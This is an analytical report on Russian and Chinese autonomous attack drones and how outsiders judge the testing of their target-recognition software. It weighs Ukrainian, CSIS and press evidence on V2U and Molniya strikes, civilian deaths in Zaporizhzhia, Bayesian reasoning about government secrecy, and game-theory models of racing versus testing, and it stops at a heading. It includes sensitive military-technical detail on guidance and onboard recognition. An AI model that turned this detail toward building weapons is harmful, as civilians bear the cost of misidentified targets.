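The Molniya, which Russia uses in Ukraine, is a small fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood. It first appeared at the front in May 2024 and cost about $300. A later twin-engine version, the Molniya-2, can fly up to 80 kilometers. A reconnaissance version with better optics and a satellite link costs about $5,000.

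The basic design has terminal guidance. Once the pilot marks a target, the software follows a moving patch of the picture that stands out from its background and corrects the drone's course to stay on it. According to Bondar, the software does not classify what it follows, so it can't distinguish a tank from a bus.

This kind of guidance can fail if the software loses the patch. For example, a truck might drive behind a tree, and the drone might lock onto a car that comes out the other side. This is fairly easy to test, because engineers can fly drones at a moving vehicle on a range and count how often they lose the target, without having to photograph tanks in every kind of weather.

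According to reports from September 2025, Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and about 400 Lancets that month. Even at $5,000 each, which is probably too high, the Molniyas would have cost $11 million, compared with $20 million for the Lancets. All of the mass-produced versions have basic AI functions, so Russia has fielded cheap terminal guidance on a large scale.

But these figures are for launches, and don't show how many drones hit their targets or how many needed the software to do so. A list of what each of the 2,200 drones struck would be an excellent record of how the software performs, but Russia hasn't published one, if it has one.

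### V2U

V2U, another small winged drone, is the one that most plausibly chooses its own targets. It carries a warhead of up to three kilograms for 40 to 60 kilometers, and a gasoline version can fly more than 100. A reconnaissance version carries extra batteries instead of a warhead and lands by parachute. Russia does not acknowledge V2U, as Bendett told Jacobsen, so almost everything outsiders know about it comes from Ukraine.

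The V2U drone navigates with onboard sensors, including a laser that measures its height, and stored terrain data, so it can fly low for long distances while Ukraine jams satellite navigation. Its computer is a Jetson Orin, a small module that the American company Nvidia sells to students and robot developers for a few hundred dollars.

The computer reportedly runs YOLOv5, an image-recognition program that anyone can download. YOLOv5 draws boxes around the objects it detects in a single video frame and gives each box a label, such as "truck" or "person", and a confidence score. The developer decides which labels count as targets and how high the score must be before the drone attacks.

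Bondar writes that V2U recognizes objects by contrast, shape and motion rather than by "semantic classification". That would be odd for YOLOv5, which normally sorts objects into classes and can't detect motion from a single frame. Either the Russian developers changed the program or the description is inaccurate. If the program does use classes, it contains a list of what it can recognize, which would be useful to anyone investigating the drone.

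The required score also matters a great deal. Suppose a V2U flies over 100 civilian vehicles and one military truck. Its software recognizes military trucks 90 percent of the time and mistakes 5 percent of civilian vehicles for them. On average, it will flag five civilian vehicles and 0.9 military trucks, so about 85 percent of the vehicles it flags will be civilian. Requiring a higher score would protect more civilians, but the drone would miss more military trucks. Neither V2U's required score nor its error rate is public.

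Ukraine's experience suggests that reliable target recognition is hard. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a Ukrainian officer says that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see, including tanks in open fields, even though the software had been trained on such footage. The founder of a German company that works with Ukraine says its model identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty. But the percentages shown in the company's demonstration seem to be the software's own confidence scores. A score of 90 percent doesn't mean the software is right 90 percent of the time unless someone has checked its scores against labeled pictures. V2U's software could be better or worse than either example.

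### Is V2U fully autonomous?

The case for V2U's autonomy depends heavily on the lack of communications equipment in later drones. Drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained LTE modems, which connect to the mobile phone network, but those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of communication. BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* describes a drone that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's forces, examined that autumn. It could not be jammed because it neither sent nor received signals.

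Nobody can call off a V2U after launch without a radio link, but this doesn't prove that the drone chooses its own target. In the 1980s, American Tomahawk cruise missiles navigated by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, and people chose their targets in advance. A V2U could use its camera the same way to reach a fixed point on the map.

The recognition software makes it likely that the drone selects its own targets. A drone heading for fixed coordinates would have little use for a program that detects trucks and people, except perhaps to adjust its aim at the end. The late-2025 versions were therefore probably autonomous in the American directive's sense, with people choosing the area and the types of target and the drone choosing the individual target. Bondar's summary says that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, which seems fair, though Bondar is sometimes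 more confident elsewhere in the report.

The report doesn't give the number of drones recovered without modems. If five were recovered, up to 45 percent of the V2Us in use that autumn could still have had modems, by the same calculation that sets an upper limit on failure rates. The change may also have been an experiment with a single batch, although the 2026 reports make that less likely.

Bondar's most alarming example is from May 2025. Seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, then circled and attacked together. The report says this shows that the drones selected targets and made decisions as a group.

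It shows much less than that. The attack happened before Ukraine had found any V2U without a modem, and the drones it intercepted during the next two months all reportedly had one. A person may have seen the vehicles on video and redirected the drones. Observers on the ground couldn't have known the planned mission unless someone later read it from a captured computer. Even the circling is weak evidence, because ordinary hobby autopilots make winged drones circle when they wait at a point.

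The evidence for swarming is weaker still. V2Us fly in groups of six or seven at staggered heights, with distinctive markings on their wings. Bondar suggests that the drones may recognize one another's markings through their cameras, which would let the others take evasive action and regroup if one falls. Bondar calls this interpretation inferential. The markings could also help Russian crews tell the drones apart before launch, and drones with slightly different stored routes would look like a formation. Recovering software trained to recognize the markings would settle the question. Frontliner repeats the swarm claim without these reservations and reports "dozens" of drones instead of six or seven.

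Most of the developers, soldiers and analysts whom Euromaidan Press interviewed said that such weapons did not exist by early 2026. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War said that automatic decision-making was "still missing", but one Ukrainian drone developer in the same article said both sides already had the capability and did not use it widely. Part of the disagreement may be about definitions, since a drone can be autonomous under the directive and still be too unreliable for most people to call it a killer robot.

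Under Russia's own UN definition, which leaves out ordnance, V2U probably wouldn't count as a lethal autonomous weapon at all.

### Gas stations in Kharkiv and Zaporizhzhia

Reports from 2026 describe autonomous attacks in more detail. Beskrestnov, who now advises President Volodymyr Zelensky, said in an interview reported by Gwara Media (2026) that V2U drones attacked gas stations in Kharkiv in May. He also said that Russia had put AI on new Molniya drones along the entire front. By his account, an operator can send such a drone in a certain direction to attack the first warehouse it detects. If so, the new Molniya can find a target itself, rather than only follow a patch of pixels that a pilot has marked.

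On July 6, a Molniya drone killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia, including a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets. Kramer's New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, gives the fullest account. Operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station, where it was supposed to find its exact target, most likely propane tanks, by itself.

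The evidence is better than it was for V2U in 2025. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting, according to Meduza (2026), a Russian outlet in exile that summarized the Times report. Ukrainian officials said the Nvidia computer was not encrypted. They could see the terrain pictures the drone used for navigation and code showing which kinds of target it had been trained to attack.

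Reporters saw only part of this themselves. They photographed the computers in two other drones from the attacks on the city, and Nvidia confirmed which model the computers were. As Meduza notes, the Times didn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relies on the same Times report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

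Bondar told Kramer that the Nvidia module is "the best proof" that Russia is experimenting with autonomous AI. The code is surely better proof, because a student's robot could use the same module. Bondar also said that these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind. But the CSIS report had already said in April that Russia was still developing V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties", which may have been injuries or poorly documented deaths.

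Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, writes that the drone "determined targets on its own". Whether it did depends on what counts as the target, because a person had chosen the gas station. If the drone could attack only there, its choice between a propane tank and a pump resembles choosing which vehicle to hit in a column an officer has pointed out, and the American directive might class it as semi-autonomous. If it would have attacked any propane tank it passed on the way, it was autonomous. The published accounts don't settle which was the case, though the drone's code might.

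It is also doubtful that target selection caused the deaths, because the drone crashed into a wall while trying to reach the gas station. That is a navigation failure, and a drone flying to fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, said the drone had trained in virtual reality to follow specific objects. Such training could leave a drone unprepared for obstacles in a real city, though nobody has shown that this caused the crash. In any case, better software would not have made it safe for civilians when Russian operators sent an explosive drone to a gas station in a city.

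Ukrainian officials say that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in the city of Zaporizhzhia since May. They don't know why Russia chose gas stations as targets. It may have done so because gas stations are easy to recognize and don't move. The city is also on the Ukrainian side of the front, so a drone that hit the wrong target there would be unlikely to harm Russian troops. Ukraine has been testing its own self-targeting drones in Crimea, with no reported deaths.

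Russian officials have become more open about the technology. On August 28, Deputy Defense Minister Yunus-bek Yevkurov said that Russia was paying special attention to AI modules that can find and strike targets on their own, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language service (2026). Sputnik's headline is about attack drones in general, but Yevkurov had just been talking about interceptors, so he may have meant modules that find other drones in the air. That would be a much easier task, with far fewer civilians in view.

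A week later, RT's *Russia Has Long Used Such Technologies* (2026) quoted Russian experts who praised their country's lead. The state broadcaster was responding to Beskrestnov's interview, so its article adds little independent evidence. RT also reports Beskrestnov's claim that Russian software recognizes soldiers by their weapons. A test of that software would have to include hunters, police officers, people carrying tools, and soldiers trying to surrender while still carrying rifles.

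### Geran drones and their cameras

Geran is Russia's name for the long-range attack drones it developed from the Iranian Shahed. Some now carry cameras and small computers, which reports often treat as evidence of autonomy. Frontliner dates the first Shahed with a camera and an AI module to June 2025, but that drone also had a radio control system, so a person could have been flying it.

The Molfar Intelligence Institute and the technology outlet AIN, both Ukrainian, describe a module called Susanin in *Autonomous Long-Range Weapons of the Russian Federation* (2026). It lets Geran-4, Geran-5 and Molniya drones navigate by comparing camera images with stored pictures. Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile navigates in a similar way, but its guidance unit weighs about 20 kilograms. Susanin needs only a computer the size of a credit card, which makes it cheap enough for drones that Russia builds in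 large numbers.

Visual navigation guides a drone to its destination without satellites, but doesn't select targets. Frontliner says the Geran-4 also finds and strikes targets on its own. Beskrestnov, who has examined many Russian drones, said in September that it was only "a question of time" before Shaheds used AI to identify targets, which implies they weren't yet doing so. His account seems more reliable, because he had no obvious reason to understate the threat. Still, Bondar lists a Jetson Orin from a captured Shahed, so at least one has carried a computer capable of recognizing targets.

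*Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026) offers a different explanation for the cameras, which is that a remote pilot uses them to steer the drone, so it is not flying autonomously. Russia has carried out precision strikes on Kyiv using long-range drones with mesh networks, in which each drone can relay signals for the others. Such a network can carry video to a pilot hundreds of kilometers away.

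Determining which explanation is correct requires examining the software, which published analyses seldom do. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile*, for example, reports that Ukrainian military intelligence found 93 foreign components in a Geran-5. This finding is useful for enforcing sanctions but of little use for determining who chooses the drone's targets.

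### From the workshop to the factory

Volunteers and civilian engineers first developed the Molniya drone in garages, working closely with soldiers at the front. Russians call this loose community the "people's defense industry". When the drone proved useful, the government paid to expand production and put the company Sudoplatov in charge. Defense Minister Andrei Belousov has said he is fully satisfied with the decentralized approach, including "garage-level development and assembly".

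Project Archangel, which the businessman Mikhail Filippov founded in 2022, started as a small group of drone engineers and now trains operators in about 20 Russian cities. In August 2025 it agreed to help Kalashnikov evaluate independent developers' designs and select some for mass production. The defense ministry copied parts of Archangel's approach in Rubicon, a center whose members fight and teach. Rubicon's instructors go to the front, set up local drone schools and spread new tactics.

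This system has strengths. The people who use a drone can complain directly to the people who build it, and a design that doesn't work in mud or under jamming won't stay in use for long. Formal trials often miss such problems, and they also take time. Bendett told Jacobsen that slow certification and testing are among Russia's biggest complaints about its traditional arms industry.

But frontline demand favors hitting targets much more than avoiding mistakes. Suppose two workshops each send a brigade 100 self-targeting drones. Under jamming, the first workshop's drones hit a military target 60 times and a civilian vehicle five times, while the second's hit a military target 50 times and a civilian vehicle once. The brigade will probably ask for more of the first drone, because it wants hits, and the government will then pay to mass-produce it. This can happen even if everyone involved cares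 about civilians, as long as the brigade counts hits and doesn't count mistakes.

Removing the modem makes mistakes even harder to count. A piloted drone sends back video until the last moment, so its crew usually knows what it was about to hit, but a V2U without a modem sends nothing. Unless another drone films the attack, the developers may never learn whether their software selected a truck or a bus. Ukrainian investigators may know more than the developers do about how some of these drones failed.

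Friendly fire is an exception, since soldiers notice when a drone attacks their own side. Vadym, whose company DevDroid makes remotely controlled guns for Ukraine, told the BBC that the company left out an automatic shooting option because of this danger, as Russian and Ukrainian soldiers may wear the same uniform. Russian soldiers probably complain to Russian workshops about friendly fire too, but civilians in Zaporizhzhia have no way to report attacks on them to those workshops.

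Low prices add to the problem. Molfar and AIN argue that even if the software had a 25 percent error rate, Russia could make up for it by using large numbers of drones. The figure is hypothetical, and the argument holds only when an error means missing a target. If Russia sends four such drones and they err independently, the chance that at least one makes no error is over 99 percent. But on average one of the four will err, and if an error means attacking the wrong vehicle, sending more drones leads to more of these attacks.

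This evidence does not prove that Russia skips testing whether the software selects the wrong targets. A government laboratory could check the software before mass production, and Kalashnikov presumably runs its own trials. Bondar describes state support for designs that have proved effective in combat but does not mention such a check.

### Uran-9 and the S-70

Two other Russian failures are often cited in discussions of autonomous weapons, although neither clearly involved a bad decision by software. The first involved the Uran-9, a tracked ground robot with a 30-millimeter cannon and anti-tank missiles, which Russia tested in Syria in 2018. Its problems became public because A. P. Anisimov, a researcher at the defense ministry's Third Central Research Institute, described them at a conference in St. Petersburg that June, and Russian media reported what he said.

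Among buildings, operators could control the robot from only 300 to 500 meters away. They lost contact with it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Its sights and cannon also performed badly, and it couldn't fire accurately while moving. According to the report, ground robots would be unable to carry out ordinary combat tasks for another 10 to 15 years.

People drove the Uran-9 and fired its weapons by radio, so autonomy was not at fault. If anything, the lost connections were an argument for more autonomy. The trials seem to have worked well, since they exposed serious faults under realistic conditions and the researcher reported them frankly. The army nevertheless reportedly accepted the Uran-9 into service in early 2019. Either the manufacturer had fixed a long list of problems in a few months or the army had decided to tolerate some of them.

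The second failure involved the S-70 Okhotnik, a stealthy combat drone about the size of a fighter jet. On October 5, 2024, people near Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine filmed a Russian fighter shooting one down. The drone fell on the Ukrainian side of the front, where soldiers recovered the wreckage, including the remains of a glide bomb. Russia did not explain what had happened.

Most analysts think the S-70 drone had stopped responding to its operators and that the fighter's pilot destroyed it to keep it out of Ukrainian hands. The footage fits this account, but the drone could have stopped responding because of jamming, a broken radio or a fault in its flight software. Large drones are usually designed to turn back automatically when they lose contact. If the S-70 had this function and lost contact because its radio broke, the automatic return must have failed too. That would be a failure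 of autonomous flight rather than of autonomous targeting. Ukraine has published details of the drone's foreign components, but these don't explain why it kept flying toward Ukrainian territory.

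## How Western analysts judge testing they cannot see

Without test records, Western analysts have to infer the quality of Chinese and Russian testing from other evidence. Some of their best-known conclusions depend heavily on what China and Russia have not published.

### The American commission's case

In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence judged that there was "little evidence" that US competitors had equally rigorous procedures, but it gave little support for this judgment. Its main argument was that Russia and China had published nothing equivalent to Directive 3000.09. It described their processes for developing, testing and deploying autonomous weapons as "secret, if they exist at all".

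It cited only two press articles for this judgment. The first, a 2020 Forbes article, was cited for a statement that Russia had sent poorly performing ground robots to Syria. The robots were probably remotely controlled Uran-9s, so their failure is weak evidence of how Russia tests software. The second, a 2019 Defense One article, was about Chinese exports of the Blowfish A3, a small armed helicopter drone. Its manufacturer, Ziyan, advertises it as capable of autonomous strikes, but that isn't evidence of how much it has been tested.

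The Commission used stronger language as the chapter went on. In one passage, it wrote that the United States "cannot assume" that other countries will test their weapons properly. That is true, given the secrecy. Three pages later, it wrote that Russia and China are "likely to field" systems with less rigorous TEVV than comparable American ones. It presented no new evidence about testing in between, so it was treating the lack of evidence as a sign that testing had not happened.

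The comparison was also uneven, because the Commission in effect compared American rules with the absence of published Chinese and Russian rules, then drew a conclusion about testing on both sides. It relied on the directive, legal reviews and a set of ethical principles to judge that American procedures could ensure safe and reliable weapons, and it cited no test results for any American autonomous weapon. The US Army also had rules for Patriot, which still shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

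According to a footnote in the same chapter, Chinese experts had taken part in several unofficial dialogues with Americans on the safety of military AI over the previous year. The Commission took this as a possible sign that Beijing wanted official talks. It is also a small sign that some Chinese experts cared about safety. That is some evidence against the Commission's judgment on rivals' procedures, which does not mention the dialogues.

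The Commission's task may have affected how it interpreted the silence. Klare (2021), in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, written for the Arms Control Association, pointed out that Congress had asked the Commission to consider how the United States could keep its technological advantage. He found a "distinct Cold War character" in the draft report. The Commission's low opinion of rivals also supported its opposition to a ban on autonomous weapons, since it argued partly that China and Russia would probably not keep their promises. None of this makes the judgment wrong, and the Commission did accept arms-control experts' advice on the danger of nuclear escalation.

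### How much silence proves

A simple calculation shows how little an analyst can learn from a secretive government's silence. The numbers here are invented. Suppose an analyst starts out undecided, giving a 50 percent chance that a state tests carelessly. A careful state would stay silent about its testing 90 percent of the time, because it doesn't want to help enemies find weaknesses. A careless state would stay silent 99 percent of the time. The chance that a silent state is careless is then:

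(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.52

The silence has moved the analyst from 50 percent to about 52 percent.

American intelligence agencies use "likely" for chances of roughly 55 to 80 percent. The Commission gave no number for its own "likely", but suppose it meant 70 percent. Moving from an even chance to 70 percent would take evidence more than twice as probable from a careless state as from a careful one, and in this example silence is only 1.1 times as probable. The rest would have to come from other evidence, such as corruption or Russia's record with other weapons. An analyst could reasonably start at 70 percent for those reasons, but the silence would then raise the figure only to 72 percent.

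The assumption that careful states usually stay silent is realistic. A 2006 guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which the Commission cited, listed eight countries that had procedures for reviewing the legality of new weapons and had shared the documents establishing them. NATO alone had 26 members at the time, so most of them either had no such procedure or had not shared the documents. Armed forces are generally even more secretive about weapon trials than about legal reviews.

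Further years of silence about testing add very little evidence of carelessness. An analyst who counted each one as new evidence would be about 90 percent sure of carelessness after 23 years, even if a single secrecy policy explained the silence throughout.

Analysts have made even odder inferences from a lack of evidence. In 1976 Team B, a panel of outside experts, reviewed the CIA's estimates of Soviet power. The panel had no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a way to find submarines without using sound, and suggested that the lack of evidence might mean the Soviets had already deployed one. This reasoning doesn't really test the conclusion, because it treats both evidence and its absence as support.

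A lack of published test information is much more informative when the organization usually publishes it. For example, the Pentagon's office for operational testing publishes a report every year, so if it suddenly left out an aircraft it had covered for a decade, outsiders would be right to wonder why.

### When missing evidence matters

A lack of evidence is also more informative when the activity would be hard to hide, as with Kronshtadt's missing swarm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a drone swarm in regular use in Ukraine would have a 95 percent chance of leaving public evidence. If nobody found any, an analyst who had put the chance that Russia was using one at 50 percent would lower it to about 5 percent.

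The same reasoning is much weaker for China, which has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. If a Chinese swarm that chose its own targets had only a 10 percent chance of leaving public evidence, an analyst who started out 50 percent sure that the PLA had one would drop only to about 47 percent after finding no evidence.

Some tests are also easy to see. In September 2024, China fired an unarmed intercontinental missile about 11,000 kilometers into the Pacific, its first such launch there since 1980. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, concludes in *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) that the launch probably let China check the missile's performance at full range. China could hardly have hidden such a launch, so for 44 years outsiders could be confident that it wasn't running such tests.

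Nothing comparable exists for a drone's recognition software. Engineers can test it on recorded video in an ordinary office building, and even a flight trial looks much the same from a satellite whether software or a pilot picks the target.

### What official and expert assessments contain

 

The Pentagon has reported to Congress on China's military every year for 25 years. The 2025 edition has sections on China's AI industry and emerging technology, but neither describes how the PLA tests AI weapons or estimates how good the testing is. This omission also proves little. *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (2025) notes that the edition concentrates on new developments instead of repeating earlier analysis. The Pentagon also prepares a classified version, which may cover testing.

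The Department of War judged that the AI features advertised at the 2024 Zhuhai air show were either aspirations or modest abilities for narrow tasks. Several uncrewed systems still generally needed people to program fixed targets, fly them remotely or provide extensive inputs. This is useful evidence about what China was selling in 2024, but the PLA may have had better systems that it didn't show, and the field moves fast enough that two-year-old evidence may be out of date.

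The Pentagon links corruption in procurement to malfunctioning lids on missile silos and, possibly, to a new submarine that sank beside its pier. It also reports that in March 2024 He Weidong, then one of the PLA's top leaders, criticized low-quality equipment and false reports to the leadership. These examples suggest that bad equipment can get past PLA inspectors, though none of them involves AI. The Pentagon expects the corruption investigations to disrupt the PLA in the short term but thinks they could improve it later. *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) likewise describes the overall theme as simultaneous disruption and progress.

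Politics affects the tone of these reports. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) observed that the 2025 edition moved away from recent warnings about China's buildup and highlighted President Trump's efforts to stabilize relations. A softer tone is therefore poor evidence that the PLA has become less dangerous.

Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, testified in February 2024 to a congressional commission on relations with China. He warned at the start of his testimony, *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (Stokes, 2024), that the subject is mostly intangible and "shrouded in secrecy". He said there was little public information about the AI systems the PLA had fielded, and that software was especially hard to observe. The testimony has no findings on how the PLA tests these systems.

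Stokes still concluded that none of the PLA's weapons appeared to have "meaningful levels of autonomy enabled by AI". This conclusion also relies on missing evidence, though Stokes drew a fairly reassuring inference from it where the Commission had drawn an alarming one. Stokes added that secret breakthroughs could one day surprise the United States, and asked for more intelligence work on China's progress "or lack thereof".

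Think-tank studies usually explain their methods better. RAND states how many journal articles it reviewed, and CSET explains how it found the procurement requests it studied, so readers can see why neither study could measure the quality of China's testing. CSIS could draw on captured parts when it studied Russia, but it still wrote only that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone.

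These assessments are less independent than they look. Stokes took a list of the PLA's seven main AI interests from an earlier CSET study of 343 equipment contracts, and quoted the Pentagon's 2023 report on Chinese drones. This is legitimate and footnoted, but a senator who finds that the Pentagon, CSET and Stokes agree may be counting some of the same evidence more than once.

### Four recurring errors

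**Mistaking displays for capability.** At an air display near Moscow in 1955, the Soviet Union showed foreign officers its new M-4 heavy bomber. By the usual account, some of the bombers circled back out of sight and flew past again, so the officers counted them twice. The United States then forecast a Soviet bomber fleet far larger than the one the Soviet Union built. The Commission made a milder version of this error when it used the Blowfish advertisement. The Pentagon avoided it at Zhuhai by asking what the exhibits could do at the time.

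Analysts can misjudge rivals by expecting them to act as their own governments would. In September 1962, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, largely because the risk seemed too great for a sensible government, but the first missiles had already arrived. Analysts of military AI make a similar mistake if they look only for a Chinese or Russian copy of Directive 3000.09, because China could regulate autonomous weapons through its general rules on testing equipment, and Russia through its state trials and military standards.

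This error can also make a rival look better than it is. Stokes compares China's FH-97A drone to the American "loyal wingman", a drone that flies alongside a piloted fighter. The comparison helps an American audience understand what the drone is for, but it would be a mistake to infer that the PLA also has independent testers who can fail the drone.

Analysts who cannot see what a rival is building may plan on the worst case. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American estimates allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles within about five years. Analysts had little idea how many missiles the Soviet Union was building, so they relied heavily on how many it could build. Politicians then talked of a "missile gap". In September 1961, after satellites had photographed the likely launch sites, the estimate fell to between 10 and 25 launchers. Failing to find more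 missiles was good evidence that they did not exist, because the United States now had a way to see them. Chinese state media's figure of up to 100,000 Cloud Shadow drones a year likewise describes what factories could make.

Analysts can misjudge a rival by dismissing it as backward. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, predicted in 1945 that the Soviet Union would need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb. It took four, with help from spies. Analysts would make a similar mistake today if they assumed that Chinese drones must be badly tested because some missile silo lids didn't work. Corruption in one program is a reason to suspect another, but different factories, inspectors and officers may have handled the drones.

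### Losing access to the evidence

Chinese sources have become harder for foreigners to use. In April 2023, China National Knowledge Infrastructure, the country's main academic database, cut off many foreign subscribers' access to theses, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Press reports linked such restrictions to Beijing's alarm at American think-tank studies based on Chinese data. The procurement requests that CSET studied have also gone offline.

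Russia became more closed after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The following month, it made spreading "false information" about its armed forces a crime with a maximum sentence of 15 years. An engineer who might once have criticized a robot's trials at a conference now has good reason to keep quiet. The government also stopped publishing detailed customs and budget figures, which had helped outsiders trace imported parts and military spending. Analysts can make up for some of this loss by examining captured drones, but this doesn't give them the test records.

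As sources close, the absence of public evidence of good testing becomes an even weaker sign of carelessness. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that under the old rules a careful state had a 50 percent chance of leaving no such evidence and a careless state had an 80 percent chance. An analyst who initially saw a 50 percent chance that a state was careless would raise that to about 62 percent after finding nothing. If new restrictions increase the chances of leaving no evidence to 97 and 99 percent, the analyst should raise the estimate only to about 51 percent. An analyst who fails to adjust will mistake the effects of censorship for evidence of bad testing.

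The remaining sources are also less representative. Parades, air shows and state television are still easy to follow because governments want people to see them, but foreign researchers can no longer download the kind of conference paper that describes how a seeker failed in fog. This tends to make China's weapons look more finished, and its engineers less worried, than they are.

### The case for assuming the worst

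Defenders of worst-case planning reply that underestimating a threat does more harm than overestimating it. The United States would waste money on defenses if it overestimated China's drones, but it may lose ships and their crews if it underestimates them. Suppose that preparing for a threat that turns out not to exist costs $1 billion, and failing to prepare for a real one costs $10 billion. Preparing is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the threat is real is above one in 11, or about 9 percent, so a planner can sensibly prepare for a threat that probably doesn't exist.

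They can also point to serious underestimates. The missile gap was an overestimate, but for much of the 1960s American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were too low, as the strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974. More recently, the Pentagon expected in 2020 that China's stockpile of nuclear warheads, then in the low 200s, would double over the next decade. By 2024 the stockpile was in the low 600s, according to the Pentagon, which now expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. China may have changed its plans after 2020, so the analysts didn't necessarily misread the evidence they had. But satellites can photograph the construction of missile silos, and a forecast about software would have much less evidence behind it.

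This is a good reason to prepare for the worst case, but it doesn't make that case more likely. If an analyst calls a 9 percent chance "likely" to make sure someone acts on it, the next reader may add another margin of safety. Overestimates can also do harm beyond wasting money. Belief in a missile gap helped justify an American buildup that continued after satellites showed the gap did not exist.

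The worst case for Chinese testing depends on what the reader of the analysis is worried about. For an admiral planning to defend Taiwan, it is a Chinese drone that the PLA has tested thoroughly and that works. For a diplomat worried about an accidental war, it is a drone that the PLA rushed into service and that attacks an American ship by mistake. An analyst who exaggerates the quality of Chinese testing to be safe would help the admiral and mislead the diplomat. Both would be better served by an honest estimate of how likely the testing is to be good, which each could weigh against the consequences of being wrong.

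## Formal models of rivalry and safety

The claim that rivalry makes states test less is causal, so evidence from wreckage and procurement tenders can't settle it. Several researchers have studied it with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models can show what has to be true for rivalry to reduce testing, but not whether any government has cut a trial short.

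### Belief in an arms race

The best-known version of the argument comes from Scharre (2021), an American analyst of autonomous weapons. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre argued that there is no AI arms race in the strict sense, but that believing in one could still make weapons less safe. Scholars usually reserve the term for abnormally fast growth in military spending or forces. By the definition Scharre uses, military budgets normally grow by 4 to 5 percent a year, and by more than 10 percent in an arms race. AI research accounted for about $5 billion of an American defense budget of over $700 billion in 2020, so doubling it within a year would have added only 0.7 percent to the total. In a later interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 percent and called the contest an "adoption competition".

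Spending is a poor guide to testing, however, because skipping trials saves money. Scharre worries that militaries don't yet have good methods for testing machine learning, and that a state that expects its rival to field a weapon first may accept more risk to avoid coming second. If the rival reasons the same way, the result is a "race to the bottom" on safety.

Scharre accepts that militaries have strong reasons of their own to want robust weapons. But they are also used to accidents. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, and accidents caused nearly a third of all deaths in the armed forces. A military that treats such losses as normal may be willing to use an unreliable drone.

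The article gives no case in which rivalry demonstrably led a military to cut the testing of an AI weapon, so its argument is mainly a prediction. Scharre advises governments not to talk of an "arms race" because doing so might encourage others to take shortcuts. Yet he writes that Russia and China are "undoubtedly" less concerned about safety, and quotes the National Security Commission's judgment that they will probably field less thoroughly tested systems. An American official who believes this has a reason to hurry, which is the effect Scharre warns about.

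### A game with two states

A simple game with invented numbers shows when the argument holds. States A and B are each developing a self-targeting drone, and each can test it fully or field it early. A state that fields early while its rival is still testing gains 10, and the rival loses 10. If both field early, the gains cancel out. Each state that fields early has a 10 percent chance of a serious accident, which harms only that state.

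If an accident causes a loss of 50, a side that fields early loses 5 on average from the risk of one. If the loss is 150, the average is 15. The table lists A's result first, then B's.

| A's choice | B's choice | Accident costs 50 | Accident costs 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test fully | Test fully | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Field early | Test fully | 5, −10 | −5, −10 |
| Test fully | Field early | −10, 5 | −10, −5 |
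| Field early | Field early | −5, −5 | −15, −15 |

With the less damaging accident, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If B tests, A gets 5 by fielding early and 0 by testing. If B fields early, A gets −5 by doing the same and −10 by testing. Fielding early is therefore better for A whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both field early and get −5, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both tested.

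With the worse accident, A does better by testing whether or not B tests: it gets 0 instead of −5 in one case and −10 instead of −15 in the other. Both states therefore test, without needing a treaty or trust in each other.

The dividing line is a loss of 100 from an accident, at which the average loss equals the advantage of 10. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar result for a much larger prize, AI that could do most human intellectual work. Countries in their model tend to speed up when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk of hurrying.

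This game doesn't quite capture Scharre's argument, because A's best choice never depends on B's. When the penalty for an accident is 50, A would field early even if it knew that B was testing carefully. A does so for the prize for getting ahead, so correcting its beliefs about B wouldn't change its choice.

A state's best choice begins to depend on what it expects its rival to do if falling behind hurts more than getting ahead helps. Suppose an accident lowers a state's payoff by 150 and being left behind lowers it by 20 instead of 10, perhaps because the state might lose a war. If B tests, A should test too, since testing gives it 0 and fielding early gives it −5. If B fields early, A should also field early, since it gets −15 by doing so and −20 by testing. The situation is therefore stable if both states test or if both field early.

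A's choice then depends on *q*, the probability it assigns to B fielding early. Fielding early is worth −5 − 10*q* on average and testing is worth −20*q*, so A should field early if *q* is above 50 percent. An analyst who treats Chinese silence as evidence of haste and raises *q* from 40 to 60 percent would lead A to field early. If B's analysts do the same, both states get −15, though both would have preferred to test and get 0. Opacity is harmful in this version of the game, and both sides would benefit from believable evidence that B is testing.

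### Why knowing more can raise the danger

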